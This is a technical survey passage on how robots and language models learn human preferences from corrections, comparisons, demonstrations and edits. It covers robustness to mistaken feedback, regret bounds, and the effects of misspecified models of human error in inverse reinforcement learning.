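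Fifteen people tested the method in two simulated games and on a real robot arm that poured water while moving. Learning succeeded in 89.3% of trials in both games, after an average of 15.7 corrections for the simulated drone and 16.5 for the simulated arm. The real arm had to pour at least 50 grams into a sink, and learning succeeded in 84.0% of trials after an average of 6.88 corrections. These studies did not compare the method with any other. The drone's targets were all higher than the gate it had to fly through, so people corrected it mostly near the top edge, and it learned only that edge. Xie and colleagues expect it to fail with a target below the gate.

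### One push in the wrong direction

Suppose the person in the running example slips at the first guess and pushes the cup up. The robot then discards every positive weight on closeness to the table, including the true weight of 0.5. All later pushes are correct and affect only that feature. For comparison, the gradient rule has αk = 0.5, and the slip is as large as the correct push would have been.

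| Pushes so far | Cutting method | Gradient rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One wrong | −1 | −0.25 |
| One wrong, one right | −0.5 | 0.13 |
| One wrong, two right | −0.25 | 0.31 |
| One wrong, four right | −0.06 | 0.45 |

The cutting robot's estimate rises towards zero but can never pass it, because the method never restores a candidate. The gradient rule recovers after a few good pushes. If each correction independently had a 10% chance of pointing the wrong way, θ* would remain a candidate after seven cuts only 48% of the time. Early mistakes do the most harm because the candidates are still widely spread. Xie and colleagues report that wrong cuts were the main reason for failure in their user studies. In one drone trial, a player pressed "up" by mistake at the beginning and could not correct the error afterwards.

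Bias can also turn the cut the wrong way once the estimate is near θ*, because a person's habitual pull towards the body can then outweigh the intended part of a push. Averaging several corrections does not remove this bias.

Xie and colleagues suggest two remedies but tested neither. One is to relax the inequality by a margin, which moves the cut back from the guess. This would tolerate slightly wrong corrections but not clearly wrong ones, and it would slow learning. The other is to screen out mistaken corrections statistically before cutting.

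### Letting the candidates lose a vote

*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tolerates mistakes without identifying them. The robot learns from comparisons, in which a person says which of two trajectories is better. It collects N answers before ruling out any rewards, and each candidate reward gets one vote for every answer it agrees with. The strict method keeps only candidates with all N votes, so one false answer permanently removes the true reward, θ*. The robust method assumes that at most a share γ of the answers is false and keeps every candidate with at least (1 − γ)N votes, rounded down. Under that assumption, θ* always has enough votes because it agrees with every true answer. With three answers and at most one mistake, two votes are enough.

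This makes learning slower. If three answers each rule out a different third of the candidates, every candidate still has two votes, so the batch removes none of them. The paper's bound on the number of questions applies only when all the answers are true. When some are false, the guarantee is only that θ* stays in the set, and the set may not shrink to θ*.

Xie and colleagues tested batch cutting on simulated robots, with neural-network rewards and simulated people, and compared it with the reward learning used in PEBBLE, an existing preference-based method. As the share of false answers rose from 0 to 30%, the score on a walking task fell from 459 to 417 with batch cutting and from 444 to 277 with PEBBLE's reward learning. On a pole swing-up task, the score fell from 138 to 111 with batch cutting and from 143 to 43 with PEBBLE's reward learning.

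In these tests, γ matched the true share of false answers, which a robot would not know. In the walking task, where 20% of answers were false, performance barely changed when γ was set to 30% but dropped a lot when it was set to zero. But the guarantee holds only if the share of false answers stays within γ in every batch. If a person gets each answer wrong with a 20% chance, independently, about a third of batches of ten will contain more than two false answers. A designer would therefore have to set γ well above the average error rate.

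Some other methods train a separate network to filter out false answers, and another blends preferences to reduce the effect of any single mistake. Xie and colleagues object that filtering needs extra training and that blending can spread a false answer to the rest of the data.

A directional correction is also an inequality on θ, so the same vote could in principle apply to pushes, though Xie and colleagues tested it only on comparisons. The robot would have to wait for a full batch before making its first cut. Xie and colleagues mostly used batches of ten, and batches of five did about as well in one test. Even five pushes could take up most of a fifteen-second carry before the robot had learned anything.

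## What do regret bounds promise when feedback is suboptimal?

Suppose the robot arm has time to clear two of four objects from the table. To the person, clearing the laptop is worth 4, the cup 3, a book 2 and a lamp 1. A robot that estimates these values at 9, 8, 0.2 and 0.1 is badly wrong about all four, but it still takes the laptop and the cup. So does any robot that ranks those two above the book and the lamp, as a sixth of all possible rankings do. All these robots have zero regret, and if the person always chooses well, the person's choices in this task will not reveal the errors in the robots' estimates.

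In *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, Oki and Sakaue (2026) give a reason for judging a learner by its regret. Nobody can accurately infer a weight that does not affect the best choice, but an error in that weight causes no loss until the task changes and the error leads to a worse choice. The person can then correct the choice, and the correction gives information about the weights that caused the loss. Regret bounds use this link between loss and information to limit the total loss. They require a measure of how good the person's actions are, but not probabilities for those actions.

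### Learning from slight improvements

In *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, Shivaswamy and Joachims call the setting of the preference perceptron, described earlier, *coactive learning*. In each round, the robot proposes its best trajectory ξ_r, the person returns one, ξ_h, that is ideally better, and the robot adds ΔΦ = Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r) to θ. The task can change in any way between rounds.

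Let L be the reward that the robot's proposal loses compared with the best trajectory, judged by θ*. The feedback has *informativeness* κ, a number above 0 and at most 1, if in every round

θ*·ΔΦ ≥ κL − s

The left-hand side is the true improvement in the person's correction. The shortfall s is zero when the correction recovers at least a fraction κ of the loss, and positive when it recovers less or makes things worse. (The paper writes α for κ.) If no trajectory's feature vector is longer than F, the average regret over T rounds is at most

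2F‖θ*‖ / (κ√T) + (average shortfall) / κ

The robot does not need to know κ or s, nor does it need a well-chosen learning rate. The weights start at zero, so a different rate would multiply them all by the same number and leave the best trajectory unchanged.

### Why the total loss grows slowly

The proof compares the growth of two quantities, one of which is the squared length of θ. Each update changes this squared length by ‖ΔΦ‖² + 2θ·ΔΦ. The first term is at most 4F², and the second cannot be positive because the robot proposed the trajectory with the highest score under θ. After T rounds, the length of θ is therefore at most 2F√T.

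The other quantity is θ·θ*, which grows in each round by the true improvement, θ*·ΔΦ. After T rounds it equals the sum of the improvements. A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so this sum is at most 2F‖θ*‖√T. Adding the total shortfall to the sum and dividing by κ gives an upper limit on the robot's total loss. Dividing that limit by T gives the bound on the average loss per round.

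If every correction brought a fixed improvement, θ·θ* would grow in proportion to T while the length of θ grew only as √T, which is eventually impossible. The improvements must therefore become small or rare, whether or not θ approaches θ*. In the earlier example, the person sat where lowering the cup always brought it closer to them, and the estimate stopped at the wrong weights, although the robot's paths were right for that seat. If the person changes seats, a coactive learner may lose reward again, but the bound already includes those losses because it allows any sequence of tasks.

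This argument depends on the reward being linear. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* treats coactive learning as a case of a more general scheme, whose bound on the total loss grows in proportion to T and so does not guarantee that the average loss shrinks. Using the fact that the reward is a weighted sum reduces the bound's growth to √T.

Even then, the guarantee is weak for short interactions. The robot can lose at most 2F‖θ*‖ in one round, so without any shortfall the bound improves on this trivial limit only after 1/κ² rounds, which is 4 rounds if κ = 0.5 and 100 if κ = 0.1. Guaranteeing an average loss of at most a tenth of the maximum takes 400 rounds at κ = 0.5, so the bound guarantees practically nothing for five pushes in a fifteen-second carry.

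Shivaswamy and Joachims also prove that no algorithm can do better than 1/√T in general. In their worst case, each round depends on a weight that no earlier round has tested, so even perfect corrections do not help with the next task. This worst case needs as many weights as rounds, so better bounds may be possible when a robot has only a few features.

### Shortfalls that do not average out

An occasional bad push does little harm. The same bound holds for expected regret even if the inequality is true only on average over what the person might do. But a persistent shortfall stays in the bound no matter how many rounds there are.

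In the laptop example, a person with β = 1 mistakenly carries the cup over the laptop 27% of the time, losing 1 unit of reward each time. If the robot proposes the detour, the person's choice lowers the reward by 0.27 on average. If the robot proposes the direct path, their choice raises it by 0.73 on average, which is 0.27 less than the best possible improvement. The inequality therefore holds in both cases with κ = 1 and s = 0.27, and the bound approaches 0.27 as T grows.

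The robot actually does lose that much. As shown earlier, the gradient rule makes it plan to go over the laptop about as often as the person does by mistake. A robot with the correct Boltzmann model could recognise these mistakes and stop copying them, so this robot loses 0.27 per carry by not modelling human error.

Shivaswamy and Joachims tested whether people's ordinary behaviour contains real improvements, using data from 16 students who each used Google to answer ten questions. They moved the results a student had clicked to the top of the list and compared the new ranking with the original, using relevance judgements from five assessors. The new ranking was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. Clicks remained informative even when the experimenters reversed the results or swapped the top two. Clicking involves no motor skill, though, so the result may not carry over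 to pushing an arm.

### Teaching two robots to handle groceries and household objects

*Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) applied the perceptron to two robots with seven-jointed arms. A PR2 did 35 household tasks and a Baxter did 16 grocery checkout tasks. The features described the arm's posture, the object's motion and the properties of nearby objects, so the robot could learn not to carry liquids over electronics. Users viewed the proposed motion in a simulator before the robot carried it out. They could pick a better trajectory from a ranked list or correct a single waypoint. On the Baxter, they corrected waypoints by moving the robot's arm.

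For an offline comparison, experts rated 3,400 trajectories from 1 to 5. The table shows the rating of each method's top choice divided by the best available rating, averaged over 20 rounds of feedback.

| | Baxter, groceries | PR2, household |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with no preferences | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Hand-coded preferences | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Maximum margin planning, online | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Preference perceptron | 0.89 | 0.85 |

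The online version of Ratliff and colleagues' maximum margin planning received the same kind of feedback but treated every correction as the ideal trajectory, and over time it accumulated contradictory examples. It performed much worse, even though Jain and colleagues set its regularisation in hindsight, which should have helped it. This supports treating a correction as an improvement, not necessarily the ideal.

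Seven people then trained the real robots, five on the Baxter and two on the PR2, on ten tasks of varying difficulty. They gave feedback until they were satisfied. On the Baxter this took about three choices from the list, two waypoint corrections and 5.5 minutes per task. Users rated their own final trajectories at 3.8 out of 5 on average, so they were satisfied with motions that were not ideal. After about five pieces of feedback, the learned ranking overtook one trained on the experts' labels. The worst-case bound guarantees almost nothing after five rounds, so these tasks must have been far easier than the worst case.

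### Observing choices instead of corrections

In *online inverse linear optimisation*, the learner predicts what the person would choose from a set of options, then sees their choice. The person does not respond to the robot's proposal. The standard theory assumes that each choice is the best available under θ*.

Bärmann and colleagues (2017) showed that gradient descent keeps the total regret within order √T. Their result follows from the squared error V = ‖e‖² used earlier to study convergence. An update changes V by α²‖ΔΦ‖² − 2α(e·ΔΦ), where e = θ* − θ. The robot's prediction scores at least as well as the person's choice under θ, so e·ΔΦ is at least θ*·ΔΦ, which is the robot's loss L. Adding up the changes over all rounds, and using the fact that V cannot fall below zero, gives

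total loss ≤ V(0)/2α + (α/2) Σ‖ΔΦ‖²

With α proportional to 1/√T, both terms are of order √T. Apart from the second term, the initial error limits how much reward the robot can lose, because any loss moves its estimate closer to θ*.

An optimal choice restricts θ* more than this argument uses, and later work has reduced the bound. Besbes and colleagues (2021) reduced it to order d⁴ ln T for d weights. Gollapudi and colleagues (2021) reached d ln T by keeping a region of candidate weights and using its centre of gravity, much as the cutting method for directional corrections keeps a shrinking set. The region gains constraints over the rounds, and Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, estimate that the computation per round grows at least as fast as d⁵T³.

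Their own method also achieves a regret bound of d ln T, but its computation per round does not grow with T. It uses the *online Newton step*, a form of gradient descent that takes smaller steps in directions already covered by the data. They also prove that worst-case regret must be at least of order d.

| | Total regret, up to constants | Assumption about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Bärmann and colleagues | √T | Always chooses the best option |
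| Gollapudi and colleagues | d ln T, and also exp(d ln d) for any T | Always chooses the best option |
| Sakaue and colleagues | d ln T + √(S d ln T) | Loses a total reward of S through poor choices |
| Oki and Sakaue | (C + 1) d ln d | Chooses wrongly in at most C rounds, from a restricted class of option sets |

A better growth rate does not always help a robot that has little data. With three weights and all constants equal to 1, d ln T would fall below √T only after about 290 rounds. Gollapudi and colleagues' bound limits total regret over any number of rounds, but it grows as exp(d ln d), which is 27 for three weights and more than 800,000 for seven.

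To handle people who make mistakes, Sakaue and colleagues run the online Newton step with several learning rates in parallel and combine the results, so the learner does not need to know S. Their robust bound limits the robot's regret relative to what the person actually did, rather than the best option. If a person loses an average of c per round, then S = cT, and the average of this regret still goes to zero. In the long run, the robot is therefore guaranteed to do about as well as the person, but it may also lose c per round compared with the best option. For the person who sometimes lets the cup pass over the laptop, c is 0.27, the same loss as under coactive learning.

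### Detecting mistakes from contradictions

Oki and Sakaue's bound stays finite and grows slowly with the number of weights, but it requires the options to form an *M-convex set*. This means that whenever an option x has more of some item than an option y, y must have more of another item such that x and y can trade one unit of the first for one unit of the second and both resulting options are also in the set. Choosing any fixed number of items from a list, such as two of four objects, meets this condition.

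In such a set, an option is best exactly when no single swap would improve it. When the person clears the laptop and the cup, they reveal that each is worth more to them than either the book or the lamp, which gives four of the six possible comparisons among the four objects. In the simplest version of the method, the robot records these comparisons and uses any weights that agree with them. If its next prediction is wrong, the person's choice must reveal a comparison it has not recorded. The robot can therefore make at most six wrong predictions, however long it works. In general, the bound is of order d², and a more careful choice of weights reduces it to d ln d.

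A mistaken choice can put a false comparison on the list. If the robot has recorded that the laptop matters more than the cup, the cup more than the book, and the book more than the laptop, at least one of these comparisons is false. The robot then discards the list and starts again. These restarts give the factor of C + 1 in the bound, and the robot does not need to know C in advance.

The bound depends on how often a person errs, regardless of how much reward each error loses. It suits someone who nearly always chooses optimally but occasionally makes a terrible choice. If someone errs in a fixed share of rounds, C grows in proportion to T and the guarantee becomes useless, whereas the bound based on S can still be informative. Oki and Sakaue leave open whether a finite bound is possible when errors are weighted by the reward they lose.

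The arm can move continuously, so the cup's path is not a choice from an M-convex set. Oki and Sakaue note that if the options form a curved set, such as an ellipsoid, a single optimal choice reveals the direction of θ*. This holds only if the choice is exactly optimal, so it does not help when the person's hand is unsteady.

### Doing as well as the demonstrator

*A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes incremental inverse reinforcement learning (I2RL), in which learning proceeds through a sequence of sessions. Each session updates the previous reward estimate with new demonstrations. Learning can stop when another session hardly changes the likelihood of the demonstrations, or when the learned behaviour achieves nearly as much value as the expert's. The second criterion requires the expert's policy, which is rarely known. The likelihood criterion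 is practical, but it can stop learning at a wrong estimate if all the demonstrations test the same features.

*Robust Inverse Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Doshi, Hong and Bogert, 2021) summarises I2RL, a method that uses maximum entropy and allows for parts of the behaviour being hidden. The paper reports convergence and regret guarantees for the method. In its example, a robot watches two others patrol a hallway and tries to slip past as soon as it is confident in what it has learned. Unlike coactive learning, I2RL relies on a probabilistic model of the demonstrator.

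Liu and Zhu (2024), in *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, update the reward after each new state and action, without waiting for the demonstration to end. A robot would have to learn this way during a single carry. They prove regret of order ln T if the reward is linear. For other rewards, they prove a bound of order √T ln T on *local regret*, a weaker measure for problems with many local optima.

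Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, make no assumption about how the demonstrator chooses. They assume only that the true reward belongs to a known finite class of N rewards, with values between 0 and 1. After m demonstrations, the learner's value falls short of the demonstrator's by at most an amount of order

ln N / m + √(D ln N / m)

where D is how far the demonstrator falls short of the best possible value. If the cup's reward has three weights with ten possible levels each, N is 1,000. With 100 demonstrations and constants of 1, the shortfall is 0.07 for a perfect demonstrator and 0.15 for one with D = 0.1. The number of possible trajectories does not appear in the formula.

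Joshi and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood can fail under the same assumption. When several answers are equally good, maximum likelihood fits how the demonstrator picks among them, which the assumption does not restrict. Their own learner only has to find one good answer. But their guarantee, like that of Sakaue and colleagues, is relative to the demonstrator, so it does not ensure that the learner will avoid the demonstrator's mistakes.

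### Learning from edits to a draft

People who write with a language model often edit its drafts, and the edited draft is usually better but not perfect. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) therefore apply coactive learning to these edits in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*. Their regret bound keeps the shortfall term but replaces the 1/√T term with the average loss of whatever method learns to predict the preferences. For a large neural network, no comparable formula limits that loss in advance.

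The CoRLL algorithm makes the edited text more probable relative to the draft, while keeping the model close to its original version. In tests with simulated users, it learned to summarise posts even when the user rewrote only the last five tokens (word fragments) of each draft. In noisier tests, the supposedly improved text was eventually worse than the draft more than 35% of the time for summaries and 45% for a general assistant. GPT-4 still preferred the trained model's output to the original model's in 67% of comparisons for summaries and 59% for the assistant, the same as without noise.

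These wrong edits were mild, however. They occurred when none of the simulator's candidate texts beat the draft and the simulator returned the best candidate anyway. The bound depends on the size of the shortfalls, so it is consistent with a high tolerance for small errors. The tests do not show what would happen if users often made a draft much worse.

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) compare several ways of using the same edits in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*. A model can imitate the edited text, learn to prefer it to the draft, or treat the amount of editing as a cost to reduce. They tested the first two approaches, alone and combined, on an 8-billion-parameter model. A larger language model simulated a user with hidden style preferences. The training logs came from either a thorough user, who applied every preference, or a partial one, who applied a random few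 at a time. The table shows how much a thorough user then had to edit 200 new texts, relative to their length.

| | Summaries, thorough logs | Summaries, partial logs | Emails, thorough logs | Emails, partial logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitate the edit | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Prefer the edit to the draft | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Train on both | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
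| Switch between the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Imitation did worse with partial logs, as Misra and colleagues' theory predicts, because a partly corrected text is a poor target. Learning only from preferences worked well for emails, but for summaries with thorough logs it left the user more to edit than no training did. That model tended to repeat itself until it reached the length limit.

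The coactive bound does not apply to that failure. Its proof requires the person to respond to the learner's current best proposal, but the logs contained only edits to the original model's drafts, so nobody corrected the repetition when it appeared. Switching between the trained models according to how much the user edits restores some of this feedback. On the averages in the table, switching was never more than 0.08 worse than the best method, whereas training on both was 0.15 worse in one setting. Misra and colleagues' worst-case figures are about 0.16 for each method, probably because they take the largest gap in each run before averaging.

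Neither group tested its method with human editors. Misra and colleagues' measure also gives a cost of zero to any draft the user leaves unchanged. Their simulated user always edits towards its preferences, but a person in a hurry may send an email they do not much like.

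## What happens when the robot's model of human error is wrong?

Real people don't follow the Boltzmann model exactly. They have habits, misjudge how the arm will move, or think only a few seconds ahead. More data will not correct the resulting error, because the estimate converges to the wrong value.

### Where the estimate settles

Suppose the robot watches a long series of independent choices, and let p(ξ) be the share of occasions on which the person really takes path ξ. The average log-likelihood per choice approaches Σ p(ξ) log P(ξ | θ, β). Apart from a constant that does not depend on θ, this is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence

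D(θ) = Σ p(ξ) log ( p(ξ) / P(ξ | θ, β) )

so the maximum likelihood estimate converges to the θ with the smallest divergence, whose predictions fit best. Berk proved in 1966 that, under standard conditions, a Bayesian belief concentrates in the same place. If the robot's model is right, D is zero at θ*. If it is wrong, the best fit can be somewhere else.

For example, the cup can go straight past the laptop or follow a curve that keeps it one unit further away. The person cares only about that distance, with βθ = 1, so a Boltzmann person would take the curve 73% of the time. But on 20% of carries this person takes the straight path out of habit, without considering the laptop, so they take the curve on only 0.8 × 0.73 = 58% of carries. A Boltzmann person with βθ = 0.34 would take it equally often.

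| Straight path out of habit | Curve taken | Where the estimate of βθ settles |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 73% | 1 |
| 20% of carries | 58% | 0.34 |
| 32% | 50% | 0 |
| 40% | 44% | −0.25 |

With a 40% habit, the robot wrongly concludes that the person wants the cup near the laptop. A stronger preference would help only a little. With a 20% habit, the person takes the curve on at most 80% of carries, so the estimate cannot exceed 1.39 however strong the preference is.

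Over ten carries, chance affects the estimate about as much as the habit does. With a 20% habit, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.64 and a systematic error of 0.66. After 100 carries, the standard deviation falls to 0.2, but the systematic error stays the same. A robot that keeps a belief also becomes more certain of its mistake. Suppose it considers only βθ = 1 and βθ = −1, and the person has a 40% habit. After 100 carries, with 44 curves and 56 straight paths, the odds are about 160,000 to 1 in favour of −1.

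Checking the robot's predictions would not expose the problem, because with an estimate of 0.34 the robot predicts the curve on 58% of carries, exactly as often as the person takes it.

### Which errors are harmless?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which differences between the model and the person are harmless when data are unlimited. By their weaker standard, a difference is harmless if the learned reward has the same optimal behaviour as the true reward. Their stronger standard also requires the two rewards to rank all other ways of behaving in the same order.

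The Boltzmann model meets the weaker standard for anyone who, in every situation, takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. In the habit example, this condition holds until the habit accounts for 32% of carries, and up to that point the robot chooses the curve. Under the stronger standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong β. A model in which people always act optimally tolerates no error at all.

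The guarantee also requires that some reward available to the robot could have produced the person's behaviour. A robot with few features often fails this condition. In the earlier example, the direct path spends 2 units of time over the laptop, and the detour is 1 unit longer. In a second room, the direct path spends 10 units of time over electronics. The person's weights on length and on time over electronics are both −1, and β = 1. In each room, they go straight out of habit on 20% of carries. They still take the detour most often in both rooms, on 58% of carries in the first and 80% in the second.

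Suppose the robot knows the weight on length and sees both rooms equally often. Its best-fitting weight on electronics is then −0.27, which makes the detour around the laptop 0.47 worse than the direct path. A Boltzmann person with the true weights would almost never go straight in the second room, so the robot treats each habitual slip there as strong evidence against those weights. It therefore carries coffee over the laptop, although the person usually avoids doing so.

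Errors about the task are harder to tolerate than errors about the person. Skalse and Abate prove that, under any of the standard models, a robot may learn a reward with the wrong optimal behaviour if it is wrong about how actions change the state or how heavily the person discounts the future. Many rewards lead to the same behaviour because they differ only by bonuses that cancel out along any path when discounted at the person's rate. If the robot assumes a different rate, the bonuses no longer cancel, and the reward it learns can favour different behaviour.

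*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) reports that a very wide class of models cannot guarantee robust inference even when the error in the discount rate, the dynamics or the observed behaviour is arbitrarily small.

### Does a nearly correct model give a nearly correct reward?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more optimistic conclusion under stronger assumptions, but they began with a negative result. For any task with continuous actions and any set of data, they can construct a person whose behaviour is as close to the robot's model as one likes, but whose true reward is far from the robot's estimate. The estimate's squared error is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards.

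Suppose the robot senses one push, which lowers the cup by exactly 6 cm, and infers that the person cares a lot about height. The constructed person does not care about height, but the probability density of their pushes has a huge spike in a tiny interval around 6 cm. In the paper's example, the spike multiplies the density by a billion. The interval is so narrow that the person's behaviour is almost identical to the model's predictions, even though 6 cm is their most likely push.

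This depends on choosing the person after seeing the data. If the same person pushed again, the push would almost certainly fall outside the interval. Hong and colleagues consider the case unlikely in practice and look for conditions that exclude it.

Their condition is *strong log-concavity*. As a function of θ, the log-probability of every action must curve downwards by at least some c > 0. Under this condition, they state that

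E‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) D(θ*)

where D is averaged over the situations the person gets into. The bound is linear in D for the squared error, so halving the distance to θ* requires cutting the divergence to a quarter. It also leaves out sampling error, because they define θ* as the value that a correct model would infer from the same data.

One step of the published proof averages a log ratio over the wrong distribution. With unlimited data, a shorter argument gives the same bound and requires log-concavity only of the robot's model. The robot's average loss at θ* exceeds its minimum by at least (c/2)‖θ̂ − θ*‖². This excess equals D(θ*) − D(θ̂), which is at most D(θ*).

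In the habit example, c is about 0.197 over the relevant range, and D(θ*) is 0.050 with a 20% habit and 0.189 with a 40% habit. The bound therefore allows errors of up to 0.71 and 1.39, respectively, and the actual errors are 0.66 and 1.25. The bound is fairly tight, but it does not rule out a reversed preference. To keep the error below 0.1, the habit would have to account for less than about 3% of carries.

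Log-concavity fails whenever an action becomes less attractive as a weight rises and then more attractive again, so it rules out more than contrived spikes. Hong and colleagues give a small grid in which moving up is the best choice for θ between 0 and 4 and between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. Something similar could happen with the cup if moving left began both the shortest path, for someone who hardly minds the laptop, and the widest detour, for someone who minds it very much.

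They also apply the condition to the person, which excludes even the simple habit. As the preference for distance grows, the log-probability of the straight path falls and then levels off, because the habit never disappears. A concave function cannot level off after it starts to fall.

When very different rewards lead to nearly the same behaviour, c is close to zero and the bound becomes useless. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* found that a tiny error can still be harmful in this way. The paper's bounds on D for particular biases are also very loose. In its grid experiments, which have five actions, rewards of up to 4 and a discount factor of 0.98, an error of only 0.01 in the person's beliefs about where their actions lead gives a bound on D of 1,000.

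The experiments were more encouraging, because the error in the reward was small when the divergence was small in both settings tested. In the first, a simulated person walked towards a goal worth 3 in three grids of 8 by 4 cells, with a 30% chance of slipping in another direction at each step. The person either underestimated this chance or discounted the future too heavily, and the robot chose among 64 possible values for the goal. In the second, the game Lunar Lander, the robot had to infer the landing pad's position from 10,000 observed actions, choosing among 32 candidates. Some simulated pilots misjudged the engine's power, and others had not finished learning to fly.

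Ten people then played Lunar Lander with simpler controls. They tended not to allow enough for gravity, and crashed before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a network to copy the pooled play and treated the copy as the true human behaviour. As they shifted the robot's model from near-optimal play towards this copy, the error in the inferred reward fell. These conditions were favourable, because a designer working with a new person has no such copy to shift the model towards. All these tests also had only one unknown reward parameter.

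### Is it a habit or a preference?

A robot could try to infer the habit along with the preference. Suppose the laptop is sometimes on the other side of the table, so that the straight path is the one further from it. The person with the 40% habit takes the straight path on 56% of carries when it passes the laptop and on 84% when it avoids the laptop.

Someone without any habits would take the straight path as often as the habitual person in each case if their weights (times β) were 0.70 on distance from the laptop and 0.95 on straightness. But when the straight path passes the laptop, this person wants the robot to take it, while the habitual person wants the robot to take the curve.

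More varied data can separate these two explanations. If the curve stayed five units further away instead of one, the habitual person would take it 60% of the time and the other person 93%. But *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that if the robot assumes nothing about how people choose, some rival explanation will always fit the data.

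They describe a person as a reward combined with a *planner*, which turns any reward into behaviour. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward, because a planner may ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour. So a robot that knew what someone would do in every possible situation could not tell from that alone what they wanted. Whatever the robot did, its regret under some compatible reward would be at least half of the worst possible regret.

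The usual remedy, preferring simple explanations, does not reliably rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour, and some absurd explanations are hardly any longer. For example, the person may want nothing and just happen to behave this way, or they may want to make precisely the movements they make. An explanation in which the person has the opposite preferences and always chooses badly is also about as short as the true one. In the Boltzmann model, reversing the signs of both β and θ gives this explanation.

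The proof requires a programming language in which these constructions are short, as they are in ordinary languages. The further claim that the true explanation is longer than the absurd ones is only a conjecture. The argument for it is that a full account of human bias would need a lot of detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

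Preference learning is still possible despite this result, because every practical method assumes something about the planner. Even the assumption that β is positive rules out the mirror image. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, since they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour and no observation can establish them. People must share many of these assumptions, otherwise they could not agree so often about what others want.

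In principle, a robot could also use evidence about how a person decides. In one example, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker. She may think she has the better hand and want to win, or think she has the worse hand and want Bob to win. If she calculated the odds from the cards, she probably wants the money, but if she judged by Bob's confident manner, she may want to flatter him. To use this evidence, the robot would need another assumption, about what each part of her reasoning stood for.

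### Learning the errors from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested two sets of assumptions that might be enough for a robot to learn how a person plans. Both include the assumption that the person plans the same way across similar tasks. The robot also either knows the reward in some of those tasks or assumes that the person is close to optimal.

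They simulated 12 kinds of people in mazes of 14 by 14 cells. Some were perfect, and others were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted by nearby rewards, with or without Boltzmann noise. They trained a neural network to represent the planner using some of the people's behaviour, then searched for the reward that best explained the rest. With known tasks, the robot received 7,000 examples with their rewards and inferred the rewards for another 1,000. The table shows how much of the best possible reward the robot earned by planning with the inferred rewards.

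| Robot's planner | Average of all 12 | Optimal person | Boltzmann person | Noisy and easily tempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% | 52.8% |
| Assumed Boltzmann | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% | 77.3% |
| Learned from known tasks | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% | 98.5% |
| Learned, starting from optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% | 75.8% |
| Learned, with no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

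In the last row, the robot did not assume that people are roughly competent, and it learned almost nothing useful, as one would expect from the impossibility result.

Shah and colleagues were cautious about the gains because the network planned poorly. When the person was optimal, an exact planner earned 98.1% and the learned ones between 86% and 89%. They concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. The averages are more favourable to learning them. The exact planner, which also assumed the person was optimal, averaged only 71.9% because it failed with most of the noisy people, so accurate planning did not make up for the wrong model.

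The robot can also use known tasks to identify a habit in the cup example, much as Ghosal and colleagues use a calibration phase to identify β. Suppose the robot already knows that βθ = 1 for the preference a person is pursuing. If the person takes the curve 58% of the time instead of 73%, the habit must account for 20% of carries. But estimating that share to within about five percentage points (one standard deviation) would take about 180 carries, and the estimate would apply to the person's own preferences only if the habit is the same when they pursue those.

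### Mistakes that reveal more than perfect behaviour

If the robot does have the right model, a person's errors can help it learn their weights. A perfect person takes the detour around the laptop whether their weight on time over the laptop is −1 or −2, so the robot cannot tell from their choices which weight they have. A Boltzmann person with β = 1 takes the detour 73% of the time with a weight of −1 and 95% of the time with a weight of −2.

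Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, prove that the difference in how informative optimal and Boltzmann behaviour are can be as large as information theory allows. They construct tasks in which optimal behaviour carries no information about the reward, while Boltzmann behaviour identifies it exactly, however many candidate rewards there are. The proof assumes that the robot knows β and that it also knows the exact probability of each action, which would take unlimited data to learn.

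They also simulated eight kinds of irrationality in 20 random decision problems, with 64 candidate rewards each. Some degree of irrationality led to better inference than optimal behaviour did for every kind except a distorted view of gains and losses. The most informative simulated people were moderately optimistic about where their actions would lead.

In a driving simulation, the robot had to infer a driver's reward from how they merged into traffic. With four candidate rewards, it could learn at most log 4, or 1.39, nats of information.

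| Steps the driver planned ahead | Information gained | Alignment of a point estimate with θ* |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.350 |

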